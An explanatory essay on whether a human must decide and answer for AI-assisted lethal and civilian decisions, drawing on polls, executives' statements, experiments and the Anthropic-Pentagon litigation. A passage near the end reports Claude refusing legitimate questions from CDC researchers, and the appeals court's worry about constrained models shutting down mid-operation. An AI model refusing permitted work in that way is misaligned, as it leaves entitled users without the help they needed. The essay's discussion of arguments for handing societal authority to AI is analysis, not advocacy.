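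That question is about developing weapons, and someone could want the United States to have them without wanting soldiers to use them unsupervised. But the 14-point rise in support suggests a good deal of the opposition is conditional. A government that wanted to relax its rules could probably win over many people by pointing to a rival.

None of these questions is about whether an identified person should have to explain a wrong strike, or what should happen to that person. People who insist that a human decide would presumably also want that human to answer for the decision, so the weak version may have even more support than the strong one. The polls can't confirm this, since a respondent could want a human to decide because they expect a human to make fewer mistakes, and have no view on who should answer for those mistakes.

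### Civilian decisions

Americans also want humans to decide in civilian life, including in cases where a mistake would be easier to correct. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes an online survey of 5,154 adults between July 5 and August 1, 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let AI, without human supervision, make the final decision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure. The sample was not random, but the researchers weighted it to match the adult population.

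Between 45% and 54% of respondents, depending on the decision, said that AI should not be used at all. That goes beyond the strong version of the principle, which allows software to advise the person who decides. For hiring, 34% would let AI assist but not make the final decision, compared with 26% for parole. The lower figure for parole might reflect how hard it is to undo a wrongful year in prison, though people may also distrust software more when it is used to judge whether someone is dangerous.

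Unfamiliarity with the technology does not explain this caution, since 72% of respondents in the same survey had used at least one major AI tool and 27% used AI every day. Rutgers researcher Katherine Ognyanova explained that "using a tool and trusting it fully are two different things." About three-quarters also wanted employers to disclose when AI evaluates workers or applicants. Disclosure supports accountability because people who do not know that software assessed them are unlikely to ask anyone to justify how it was used.

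Many people also distrust AI's moral judgment. YouGov (2026) polled 1,559 adult citizens on July 25–27, 2026, and found that 73% did not trust AI to make ethical decisions, while 11% did. Among adults under 30, 22% trusted it to do so.

### The argument among AI leaders

Politicians who talk about AI and war mostly use the language of the strong version, as Hegseth did before the Senate. Bills on the subject have sponsors from both parties. Leaders of AI companies use similar language about society as a whole, and in November 2026 they argued in public over whether one of them meant it.

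The argument was about superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than any human. On November 22, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Earlier that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had objected to offering people a cure for cancer in exchange for their "agency and control and voice in the future," calling it "a terrible sales pitch," according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.

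Neither named a company, but Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported on November 25 that critics had Anthropic in mind. The article, citing people familiar with internal discussions, said that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. It also quoted remarks that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made in February. He told the *New York Times* that "we really want to turn it over" to AI when lives or safety are at stake, and he told CBS that fully autonomous weapons may eventually be needed to defend democracy if adversaries deploy them first.

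Amodei replied the same day that he did not want people to "surrender human free will" to AI, and called it "absurd" to suggest that he did. In the post, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduced at length, he compared government by AI to autocracy. Autocrats have always promised better and faster decisions, he argued, but a society should not give up "legitimacy or self-determination" to get them.

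This is a version of the argument from democratic authority, and it does not depend on humans making better decisions. But Amodei applied it only to governing. He said that people often confuse government by AI with AI doing a particular task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He said that automating such tasks is "clearly desirable in many cases and will save a lot of lives" (quoted in Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*).

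Amodei also accused rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning," saying they repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products." *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, agreed with that criticism. Axios stood by its original report. The AFP story in The Straits Times noted that Amodei's post did not address the earlier remarks.

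The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, noted that Altman called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea," a view similar to Amodei's stated position. Anthropic says it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight. All these executives run or work for companies that sell increasingly autonomous systems, and Anthropic had sold shares to the public the week before. Their statements show that supporting human control is good public relations, but they are weaker evidence of how the executives would treat a particular decision.

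Amodei, Altman and Wang also leave unresolved whether a machine may decide to kill. A military strike is an exercise of state power, which Amodei wants to keep under democratic control, but it is also a specific task that a machine could carry out from start to finish. His position would seem to allow an autonomous weapon if elected officials authorized it and a commander was accountable for what it hit. Altman and Wang oppose handing over "society" or "the future," which does not settle whether a drone may choose its own target. All three could accept the middle version of the principle, but nothing they said commits them to the strong one.

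### The people who disagree

Some people think that humans should hand over important decisions to AI. As Mills describes their argument, once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to let it do so becomes irrational and perhaps unethical. Supporters draw a comparison with self-driving cars, arguing that if statistics show the cars are safer, people who insist on driving themselves put others at risk.

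This is the accuracy objection applied to society as a whole, and it is strongest where success is easy to measure. Crashes per mile are a fair test of a car, but a war has no comparable measure because people disagree about which deaths are justified and which aims are worth fighting for. Amodei accepts a limit of this kind and has said that people will often want "to stay in charge" even when they make worse decisions than AI would.

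Expecting a handover is also different from wanting one. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that the expectation is very common among people who work on AI safety, and added: "People don't always think it's good. Some people do." Elon Musk has long predicted that humans will become "like pet Labradors" to superintelligent AI, but that prediction is not an endorsement.

Among the public, the clearest dissent comes from younger voters. Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025) presented a survey of 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39, conducted from October 31 to November 2, 2025. Of these voters, 41% would support taking power from most human lawmakers and letting an advanced AI system control most public policy decisions, while 49% were opposed. Fewer, 35%, supported giving such a system control of all the world's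 largest militaries, and 56% opposed it.

Giving software control of every major army would go much further than using an autonomous weapon. It is hard to see which person could then be held accountable for a war, so supporters of the proposal seem to reject even the weak version of the principle.

The wording probably raised these numbers. The full questions, in Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025), asked people to suppose that AI continues to improve. The policy question began by stating that many Americans are unhappy with government officials. The military question gave the "express purpose" as reducing deaths from war, and did not mention that the system might fail or be misused. The Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank that sponsored the poll, called the results "stunning" and warned of a dangerous trend.

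Still, more than a third of young voters accepted the proposal. Rasmussen Reports found that 38% of the Democrats and 39% of the Republicans surveyed supported AI control of the militaries. Support differed more by ideology, at 49% among conservatives and 24% among liberals. It also fell with age, from 40% of those aged 18 to 24 to 30% of those aged 35 to 39.

This is hard to reconcile with the Fox poll if both sets of answers reflect settled opinions. Suppose people under 40 are about 30% of registered voters. If 35% of them really wanted machines to decide whom to kill, they alone would be more than 10% of the electorate, but only 7% of voters in the Fox poll gave AI the final say. Some young voters would therefore probably support AI control of armies in the abstract and still want a human to decide on an actual strike.

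Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute attributed the results to disillusionment, saying that many young people consider institutions so broken and corrupt that AI could hardly do worse. The poll did not ask for reasons, so this is one possible explanation. If it is right, part of the dissent is a complaint that the humans in charge do not answer for their decisions now, and officials could address this by explaining their decisions.

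## Why people with opposed politics accept it

People who disagree about most political questions accept this principle, and there are four plausible explanations. People in each political tradition may reach it from their own beliefs, the wording may be so vague that accepting it commits them to nothing, supporters may gain from it, or most people may share an intuition that machines should not make moral decisions.

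All four seem partly right. Religious, political and military traditions have their own real reasons for accepting the principle, but these reasons support different versions of it, and the vague wording hides the disagreement. Much of the public's support seems to rest on a belief that machines make more mistakes than people, so it could weaken if machines became clearly better.

The explanations predict different reactions if the principle became costly to follow, or if AI clearly outperformed people:

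| Explanation | If the principle becomes costly | If AI clearly outperforms people |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reasons | Each tradition keeps the version its own reasons require | Support based on dignity or democracy holds, and support based on avoiding errors falls |
| Vague wording | Support splits once a rule specifies who must do what | Most people keep the slogan and reinterpret it |
| Self-interest | Whoever has to pay drops it | Makers keep it while it protects them from blame, and armies drop it if it puts them at a disadvantage |
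| Shared intuition | Most people accept some cost to keep a human deciding | Support holds if people object to machines as such, and falls if they mainly fear errors |

### The reasons each tradition gives

Vice President JD Vance made a conservative case for human control to new officers at the US Air Force Academy on May 28, 2026. He said that if future warfare is to live up to "the moral values of our ancestors," then "decisions over life and death must be made by humans and not machines" (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Vance to USAFA Grads*). Daily Citizen's *VP JD Vance* (2026), published by the evangelical group Focus on the Family, also quoted him as saying that Americans "wage war justly." He called the officers' duty to combine lethality with conscience "an incredible burden to put on your shoulders." On this view, responsibility belongs to an individual with a conscience, who cannot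 pass it on to a tool. The chain of command connects that individual to the president and the voters.

Vance said he was endorsing a warning from Pope Leo XIV, whose first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, had appeared three days earlier. The Pope bases his argument on the dignity of every human being. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) quotes him as writing that "the decision to use lethal force cannot be delegated to opaque or automated processes." A summary by the US bishops' conference (USCCB) adds that there must always be "accountability to a human person with a clear chain of responsibility." The Pope therefore asks that a human make the decision and that a human be accountable for it, whereas Vance mentioned only the first. The two men also disagree about war. The Pope recommends dialogue, diplomacy and forgiveness, while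 Vance's speech praised airpower that can "strike critical targets across enormous distances."

Other religious groups give similar reasons. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published an April 17 letter to Congress with 20 signers, including several rabbis, a Catholic monsignor, the leaders of a Latter-day Saint women's group and the founders of a Buddhist project on AI. The signers wrote that "Humans must own the decision to take life" because a machine cannot grasp the gravity of ending one. The letter is weaker evidence of independent agreement than it looks, since ARI campaigns for the same rule. Some evangelical leaders were more enthusiastic about the technology. In a letter that hailed Donald Trump as the "AI President," they wanted powerful AI tools quickly but opposed "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control," according to The Christian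 Post's *Evangelicals dub Trump 'AI President,' call for advisory council*.

Progressives tend to start from the rights of the people a decision may harm. In Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*, Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch argued from the law of war, which requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid excessive civilian harm. *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, also appeals to the Pentagon's legal obligations.

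In civilian life, progressives base their argument on due process and civil rights. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer a hearing before it cuts off someone's welfare payments, because an eligible person could lose the means to live while waiting for an appeal. The official who decides must be impartial and state reasons. The Biden White House extended this idea to software in its 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which called for access to a person who can consider and fix problems an automated system causes.

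Libertarians often want someone to be liable for harm so that the state doesn't need to approve products in advance. Adam Thierer's book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) argues that people should generally be free to try new technologies and that society can deal with most problems afterward, partly through the courts. Relying on the courts only works if there is someone to sue. It works badly for a case like Minab, because US law largely bars claims against the government over wartime combat and over injuries abroad.

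Under the doctrine of command responsibility, military commanders answer for crimes by their forces if they knew or should have known about them and failed to act. US Army doctrine adds that commanders can delegate authority but not responsibility. Software cannot commit a crime, so command responsibility applies to it only by analogy, but an officer who has learned that delegation never removes responsibility will probably not make an exception for a machine. In a US survey described in Good Authority, service members, veterans and their families opposed autonomous weapons even more than other Americans did.

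AI companies support human accountability on grounds of both reliability and democratic legitimacy, as when Dario Amodei compared government by AI to autocracy. In a June letter to Congress, ARI (2026) and two other groups noted that AI developers warn of unreliable systems and failures that appear only in real conditions. Better engineering could remove the concern about reliability, but it would not make an AI system's authority legitimate.

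### Overlapping consensus or incompletely theorized agreement

The philosopher John Rawls asked in *Political Liberalism* (1993) how a society can remain just and stable when its citizens will never agree about religion or morality. His answer was an "overlapping consensus," in which citizens support the same political principles, each for moral reasons drawn from their own beliefs. Rawls contrasted this with the truce between Catholics and Protestants in the 16th century, which each side kept only because it was too weak to impose its own faith. The test of an overlapping consensus is therefore whether a group would still keep to the principles if it became more powerful.

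Cass Sunstein's 1995 article *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* describes a less demanding kind of agreement. People often agree about what to do in a particular case without agreeing on a theory that justifies it. For example, judges with different philosophies can reach the same verdict. Sunstein also described the reverse, in which people share a general principle but disagree about what it requires. Nearly everyone in a society may favor racial equality but disagree about affirmative action.

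Sunstein's account fits better than an overlapping consensus, which needs a single principle, because the traditions' reasons lead to different ones. The faith leaders' argument leads to the strong version. Command responsibility and liability lead to the weak version, though they also create some pressure to set limits in advance. Due process may require a person to hear an appeal but allow software to make the first decision. These groups can all endorse the sentence "a human must be accountable" while meaning different things by it, much as people do with "racial equality."

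People can agree on a particular question without sharing a theory. Human Rights Watch welcomed the encyclical, although the group bases its own case on international law. Human Rights Watch and the pope could oppose the same weapons without accepting each other's reasons.

The Trump administration's conduct also raises doubts about an overlapping consensus on the strong version. The administration can decide how the US military uses AI. Vance says that humans must make life-and-death decisions, but the administration voted against the 2025 UN resolution on autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon's new targeting doctrine envisions AI that initiates actions while humans monitor it. Vance may have meant only the middle version, or the administration may not share his view. Either way, his speech is weak evidence of what the administration would give up to keep a human deciding.

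### How much the vague wording explains

Vance's sentence doesn't name a regulator or forbid any product. It could be read as requiring an officer to approve every target, or only to turn the weapon on. ARI's June letter quotes it in support of a much more precise rule, under which a human operator must approve each target "with enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment." Vance had not asked for that rule, but it is consistent with what he said.

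The faith leaders' letter shows how agreement can become less demanding even when people try to be specific. In it, the faith leaders ask Congress to require that a person examine the choice, confirm that it is legal and authorize it before the military strikes any target that AI has recommended. The rule would cover Maven, and it would have been very burdensome on the first day of the Iran war. But they suggest exceptions for missile defense and "emergency situations." They do not define an emergency, and a government could easily argue that the first day of a war is one.

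If people agree because the principle is vague, they should start to disagree when a proposal becomes specific. They seem to, since voters in the Fox News poll split over autonomous weapons and the bills in Congress differ on important details.

The United States and China agreed on a rule for nuclear weapons even though it is fairly specific. They give up very little by following it, which suggests that agreement depends at least as much on how little a rule requires as on how vague its wording is.

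Vagueness does not explain why people care about the principle. "Use AI responsibly" is even vaguer, but few people would organize a letter to Congress to defend it. Both ARI letters also criticize the lack of a definition for "appropriate levels of human judgment", so at least some supporters want a rule that would constrain the Pentagon.

### Who gains from naming a human

A rule that makes the user accountable can protect the maker. If a commander must answer for every strike, a software company can say that its product only gave advice. Palantir made this kind of defense when it said it is not responsible for the data in Maven. None of the bills in Congress would require the military to name anyone at a supplier.

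Other supporters also stand to gain. A senior official can blame the subordinate who approved a target. Legislators get a larger role in military policy. Officers keep their authority. Vance openly appealed to this motive when he asked the new officers to be "jealous and selfish about your role as the decision-maker."

If self-interest were the main explanation, companies would support the principle only while it cost them nothing. The evidence is mixed. As Common Dreams reported, Anthropic lost a $200 million Pentagon contract and faced a government blacklist after it refused to loosen its restrictions on autonomous weapons and surveillance. OpenAI rewrote a policy against military use, which allowed it to seek Pentagon contracts. Anthropic may have expected its reputation to be worth more than the contract, but it still took a large, immediate loss. A better test would be whether suppliers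 accept liability for errors they could have foreseen.

Self-interest also can't explain why so many voters agree, since most of them don't build AI systems and will never approve a strike. At most, it explains why powerful organizations rarely oppose a principle the public already likes.

### The intuition against machines deciding

In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, Bigman and Gray tested the intuition in nine studies of people in the United States and Canada. In most of the studies, participants read that either a human or a computer would make a decision, then rated how acceptable that was from 1 to 5.

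| Decision | Human decides | Machine decides |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| Drone strike on a terrorist (average of successful and failed strikes) | 3.53 | 1.90 |

The surgery and drone studies are the most informative because participants learned how the decision turned out. People preferred the human even when the result was good, so they were not just assuming that the machine would get it wrong. Having the computer advise was much more popular than having it decide. When 100 people chose who should decide about the surgery, 4 chose the computer, 32 the doctor alone and 64 the doctor with the computer's advice.

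Bigman and Gray think the intuition comes partly from seeing machines as lacking a full mind. Participants rated the parole computer as somewhat able to think but almost unable to feel, and these ratings statistically accounted for part of its lower acceptability, though this does not prove that they caused the objection. When the researchers gave the computer an expressive voice and had it claim emotions, people thought it felt more but did not find its decisions significantly more acceptable.

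People may also dislike how they expect a machine to reason. In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett report four studies with 2,604 participants. They found that people expect AI advisers to care more about the greatest total benefit, and that people distrust advisers who reason this way.

The intuition became much weaker when people could compare success rates. Bigman and Gray asked participants to choose between a doctor and a computer for the surgery decision. When both had a 75% success rate, 7% chose the computer, but 72% did when the computer's rate was 95%. When other participants rated only one decider, a higher success rate made no significant difference. The public's reaction to better AI may therefore depend on whether people can compare it with a human. A patient who sees both success rates may choose the machine, but a voter who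 reads about one mistaken strike by an autonomous weapon has no human error rate to compare it with.

An experiment on weapons had a similar result. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, asked 999 Americans in 2022 to imagine a UN-backed attack on an insurgent camp in a Nigerian village. Participants chose between a drone with a remote human pilot and one that picked its own target. With no information about errors, 7% chose the autonomous drone. The paper's odds ratios imply that this share rose to about 13% when participants learned that the two drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents, and to about 60% when the piloted drone was modestly more likely to. A much larger safety advantage for the autonomous drone raised the share to about 65%, which was not a significant further increase.

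These results suggest that many people prefer a human mainly because they expect a human to make fewer mistakes. In a separate survey by Rosendorf and colleagues, participants guessed that the autonomous drone would misidentify its target about 55% of the time, compared with 37% for the piloted one. Concern for human dignity predicted opposition, but many people set it aside once the autonomous drone was even slightly safer. Still, some of the opposition does not depend on errors, since about a third of participants refused the autonomous drone even when it was much safer, and people who guessed that the risks were equal also tended to prefer the pilot.

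Error rates also affect opinion outside the United States. Rosendorf, Smetana, Vranka and Anja Dahlmann repeated the test in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. People in all four countries responded similarly to information about risk, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

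Researchers disagree about whether such experiments measure people's moral views. Michael Horowitz, who later led the Pentagon's revision of Directive 3000.09, found that opposition to autonomous weapons falls when they are more useful than the alternatives. In *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), the political scientist Charli Carpenter objected that Horowitz had led people to think about usefulness and had not asked about civilian harm or other moral concerns. On this view, the experiment showed only when people will depart from their moral views. Horowitz defended the study in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) and credited an earlier survey by Carpenter as its starting point. Carpenter's criticism is reasonable, but a government that wanted to use these weapons would also emphasize their usefulness, so the experiments are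 still a fair guide to how support might change in a real debate.

*Morally opposed?* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2026) classifies people by whether their view is a moral conviction and by whether it concerns the weapon itself or its results. Someone who is morally certain that autonomous weapons are wrong because they will kill civilians could consistently change their mind about a weapon that killed fewer. The paper's two national surveys found that moral conviction was common, but that some attitudes depended on results, especially the protection of civilians. A person's moral language is therefore a poor guide to whether better technology would change their view.

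Some people say that nothing would change their view. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* covered four uses of AI and found that most participants did not oppose AI, but most of those who did said they would still oppose it if it proved beneficial. People who saw the error rates might choose differently from what they predict, and they may object more firmly to some uses than to others. In a Harvard Business School study of 2,357 people and 940 occupations, Americans accepted automating about 30% of the occupations with current AI and 58% if AI became better and cheaper than people, according to *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?* from Poznań University of Economics and Business. For the other 42%, better performance was not enough.

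There is less evidence about how people respond when human control has drawbacks other than extra errors. Horowitz said in The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems* that people's moral qualms disappeared when they heard that US adversaries were already developing autonomous weapons. Jungherr and colleagues found that people who saw AI as more dangerous were slightly more willing to let the military use it. They suggest that some of these people expect rivals to build it anyway and do not want their own country to fall behind.

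The intuition may also be weaker when people face the decision themselves. Hüholt (2026) found that people were more willing to delegate a moral decision to an AI than to another human. Participants in the other experiments mostly judged whether someone else should hand over a decision. People may want officers and doctors to bear a burden they would rather avoid themselves, though the finding could have other explanations.

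Accountability seems to play a smaller role in this intuition than the principle's supporters might expect. Rosendorf and colleagues told one group that officers would be held accountable if the strike unlawfully killed civilians, but this did not make people significantly more willing to choose the autonomous drone. In another survey, 57% thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by the autonomous drone, but this belief did not predict which drone they preferred. The researchers caution that a single sentence about accountable officers may have been too weak to reassure anyone. Still, the result suggests that a promise to hold a commander accountable would not be enough to persuade the public to accept a machine that decides whom to kill.

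## Where agreement ends: how the principle should be enforced

Americans who agree that a human must make the decision to kill disagree about who should enforce that rule. On February 25, 2026, pollsters asked 1,976 adults about military AI on behalf of the think tank ITIF. According to Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026), Democrats and Republicans gave identical answers about the principle and moved apart as the questions turned to enforcement:

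| View | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| Technology companies have a responsibility to limit how people use their products, even if the government disagrees | 67% | 73% | 65% |
| AI companies should be allowed to ban uses such as domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons | 53% | 58% | 43% |
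| The government should not use emergency laws to make AI companies comply | 45% | 57% | 29% |

The gap between the parties grows from zero to 8, 15 and then 28 points. On the last question, 54% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats supported using emergency laws.

Many of these opinions may not be firm. The survey took place during the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which 56% of respondents had heard little or nothing about. Respondents also disagreed about whom they trusted most with decisions about AI. An independent scientific or ethics board was the choice of 22%, while 14% chose the military, 14% chose AI companies and 25% were not sure.

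### Five means of enforcement

One option is to wait for harm and make the people responsible pay for it. Liability leaves the choice of precautions to those who know the system best. But the economist Steven Shavell pointed out in a 1984 article, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, that the threat of a lawsuit is too weak to deter harm when the person who causes it cannot pay for all of it or may never be sued.

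Suppose a company with $10 million in assets runs a system that has a 1% chance of causing $100 million in harm. The expected harm is $1 million, but the company can lose only $10 million, so its own expected loss is $100,000. If victims sued only half the time, that would fall to $50,000. Either way, the company would have no financial reason to pay for a $200,000 test that removed the risk, even though the test would save society a net $800,000 on average. In war, the threat of being sued is weaker still, because US law largely bars suits over combat.

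Testing a system before use avoids this problem and suits irreversible decisions because it can reveal an error before the error kills someone. But testing takes time, and a system can pass and then fail in conditions the testers did not anticipate. Testing also does not identify who must explain a later failure, unless a particular official must approve the results and answer for that approval.

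A supplier can set limits in its contracts. It often knows where its product fails, and it can act without waiting for Congress. But voters cannot remove a company's executives, a customer who dislikes the terms can go to a competitor, and the supplier may not be able to tell whether the customer is complying.

Presidents and defense secretaries can issue directives, which are quick to write and can go into technical detail. Officers who ignore them face discipline. But directives are as easy to withdraw as to issue, and people outside the government usually cannot enforce them in court.

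A statute lasts longer and can apply to every supplier. Daniel Castro, a vice president of ITIF, argued that "ad hoc standoffs" with one company at a time are the wrong way to decide how the military uses AI. He said that if the government considers some AI capabilities essential to defense, Congress should debate that openly and write it into law. But Congress is slow, as the unfinished defense bill shows, and a vague statute lets the officials it is supposed to restrain decide much of what it means.

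A government can combine these means, for example by passing a statute that requires tests. But in the Anthropic dispute, the Pentagon treated one of them, the supplier's contract, as a threat to another, the chain of command.

### Anthropic's two limits

In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history of the dispute, most of which neither side contests. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon accepted those terms in July 2025, when it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

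That fall, while discussing a wider rollout, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two limits. Dario Amodei told officials that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law was not written for the kind of surveillance that AI makes possible. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

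The word "lawful" mattered most because no US law requires a person to approve each attack. The Pentagon could keep a promise to obey the law and still use Claude in an autonomous weapon.

Hegseth's best argument was that the commander in chief and the American people should determine the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives." Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said that Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If so, a commander in an emergency might have had to wait for permission from someone voters could not remove.

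Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any role in military operations beyond its usage limits. Amodei wrote on February 26 that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions," and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. Vetoing a strike is different from saying in advance that a product is unsuitable for a certain purpose. The offer of exceptions by telephone narrowed that difference, because deciding on an exception would have meant judging a particular operation.

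Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep adversaries from sabotaging military systems. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. As Lin noted, the second threat implied that the company was essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with calling it a supply chain risk.

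Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. The war with Iran began the next day. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here," but they did not reach an agreement.

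### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon contract on the day of the deadline. The Intercept (2026) quoted Sam Altman as saying the contract included the principle of "human responsibility for the use of force, including for autonomous weapon systems," but warned readers not to expect proof. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) listed three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI said these limits were better protected than Anthropic's had been.

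OpenAI's published contract language is weaker than that list. It permits "all lawful purposes" and bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. None of these requires human control over individual shots, so the clause seems to add little to the restrictions the Pentagon had already set for itself.

OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at the time, so later changes would not loosen it. But the published clause on human control has no date, and the only date for the directive comes in the next sentence, which is about testing. The Pentagon could therefore argue that a newer, looser policy applies.

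The technical limits look stronger. OpenAI runs the model only in the cloud, controls its own safety software, and keeps security-cleared staff involved. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon itself, which the contract does not allow. That argument is reasonable for a drone that has to keep working after an enemy jams its link, but it does not cover software that chooses targets on a distant server and sends the coordinates to a missile, which is closer to what happened at Minab.

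Critics concentrated on surveillance. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* argued that OpenAI's claim to have ruled out mass domestic surveillance appeared "misleading at best." On March 2 OpenAI announced new wording that bars deliberate tracking of Americans, including with data bought from commercial sources. It announced no similar change to the clause on weapons.

OpenAI has since said that it also wants a law on the highest-risk military uses of AI, though Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) does not specify which uses. The article reports that in July OpenAI published principles that repeat its three limits and say that companies should "help inform those decisions, not make them alone."

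### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9, one in San Francisco and one in Washington.

On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its criticism, and had not given the company a chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk. Once it had delivered a model, it could not see how the military was using it, change it or shut it down, so it had no technical means of enforcing the two limits. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also tested every new version before approving it, and the government had not explained why those tests would miss a hidden fault. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

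The appeals court in Washington ruled 2 to 1 for the Pentagon on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority did not reject Lin's conclusions. The law in Lin's case required a hostile motive, and the majority held that the law in its own case did not, as the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought both laws required one.

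The two courts also emphasized different facts. Lin focused on Anthropic's inability to do anything to a model after delivery, while the majority focused on what the company could do beforehand. The majority cited Anthropic's statement that it "encodes restrictions into Claude," as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), and Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, according to Lin, and Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem.

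Katsas's worry is serious because a model that refuses an order during a battle could get people killed. But commanders can plan around a limit they know in advance, and Anthropic's two limits were in the contract. At the hearing in May, Katsas had also worried that the model was "still unpredictable," and his colleague Neomi Rao had called it "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Those objections would apply to every supplier's model, and in Lin's court the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model.

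The ruling could discourage other suppliers from building in safeguards. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief by 17 former officials from administrations of both parties. They argued that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation." The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists earlier briefs supporting Anthropic from the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, retired senior officers, technology trade groups, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google. These groups agreed that the government should not have punished Anthropic, but they do not necessarily all want the limits it was defending.

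On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on November 18, saying the case raises no broadly significant legal questions. The court had not announced a decision by late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

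At the start of December 2026, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. But Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the order that contractors end all business with Anthropic. Some agencies have wanted more of the company's technology. The National Security Agency and NASA began deploying its Mythos model in the spring, according to news reports cited in Lin's order.

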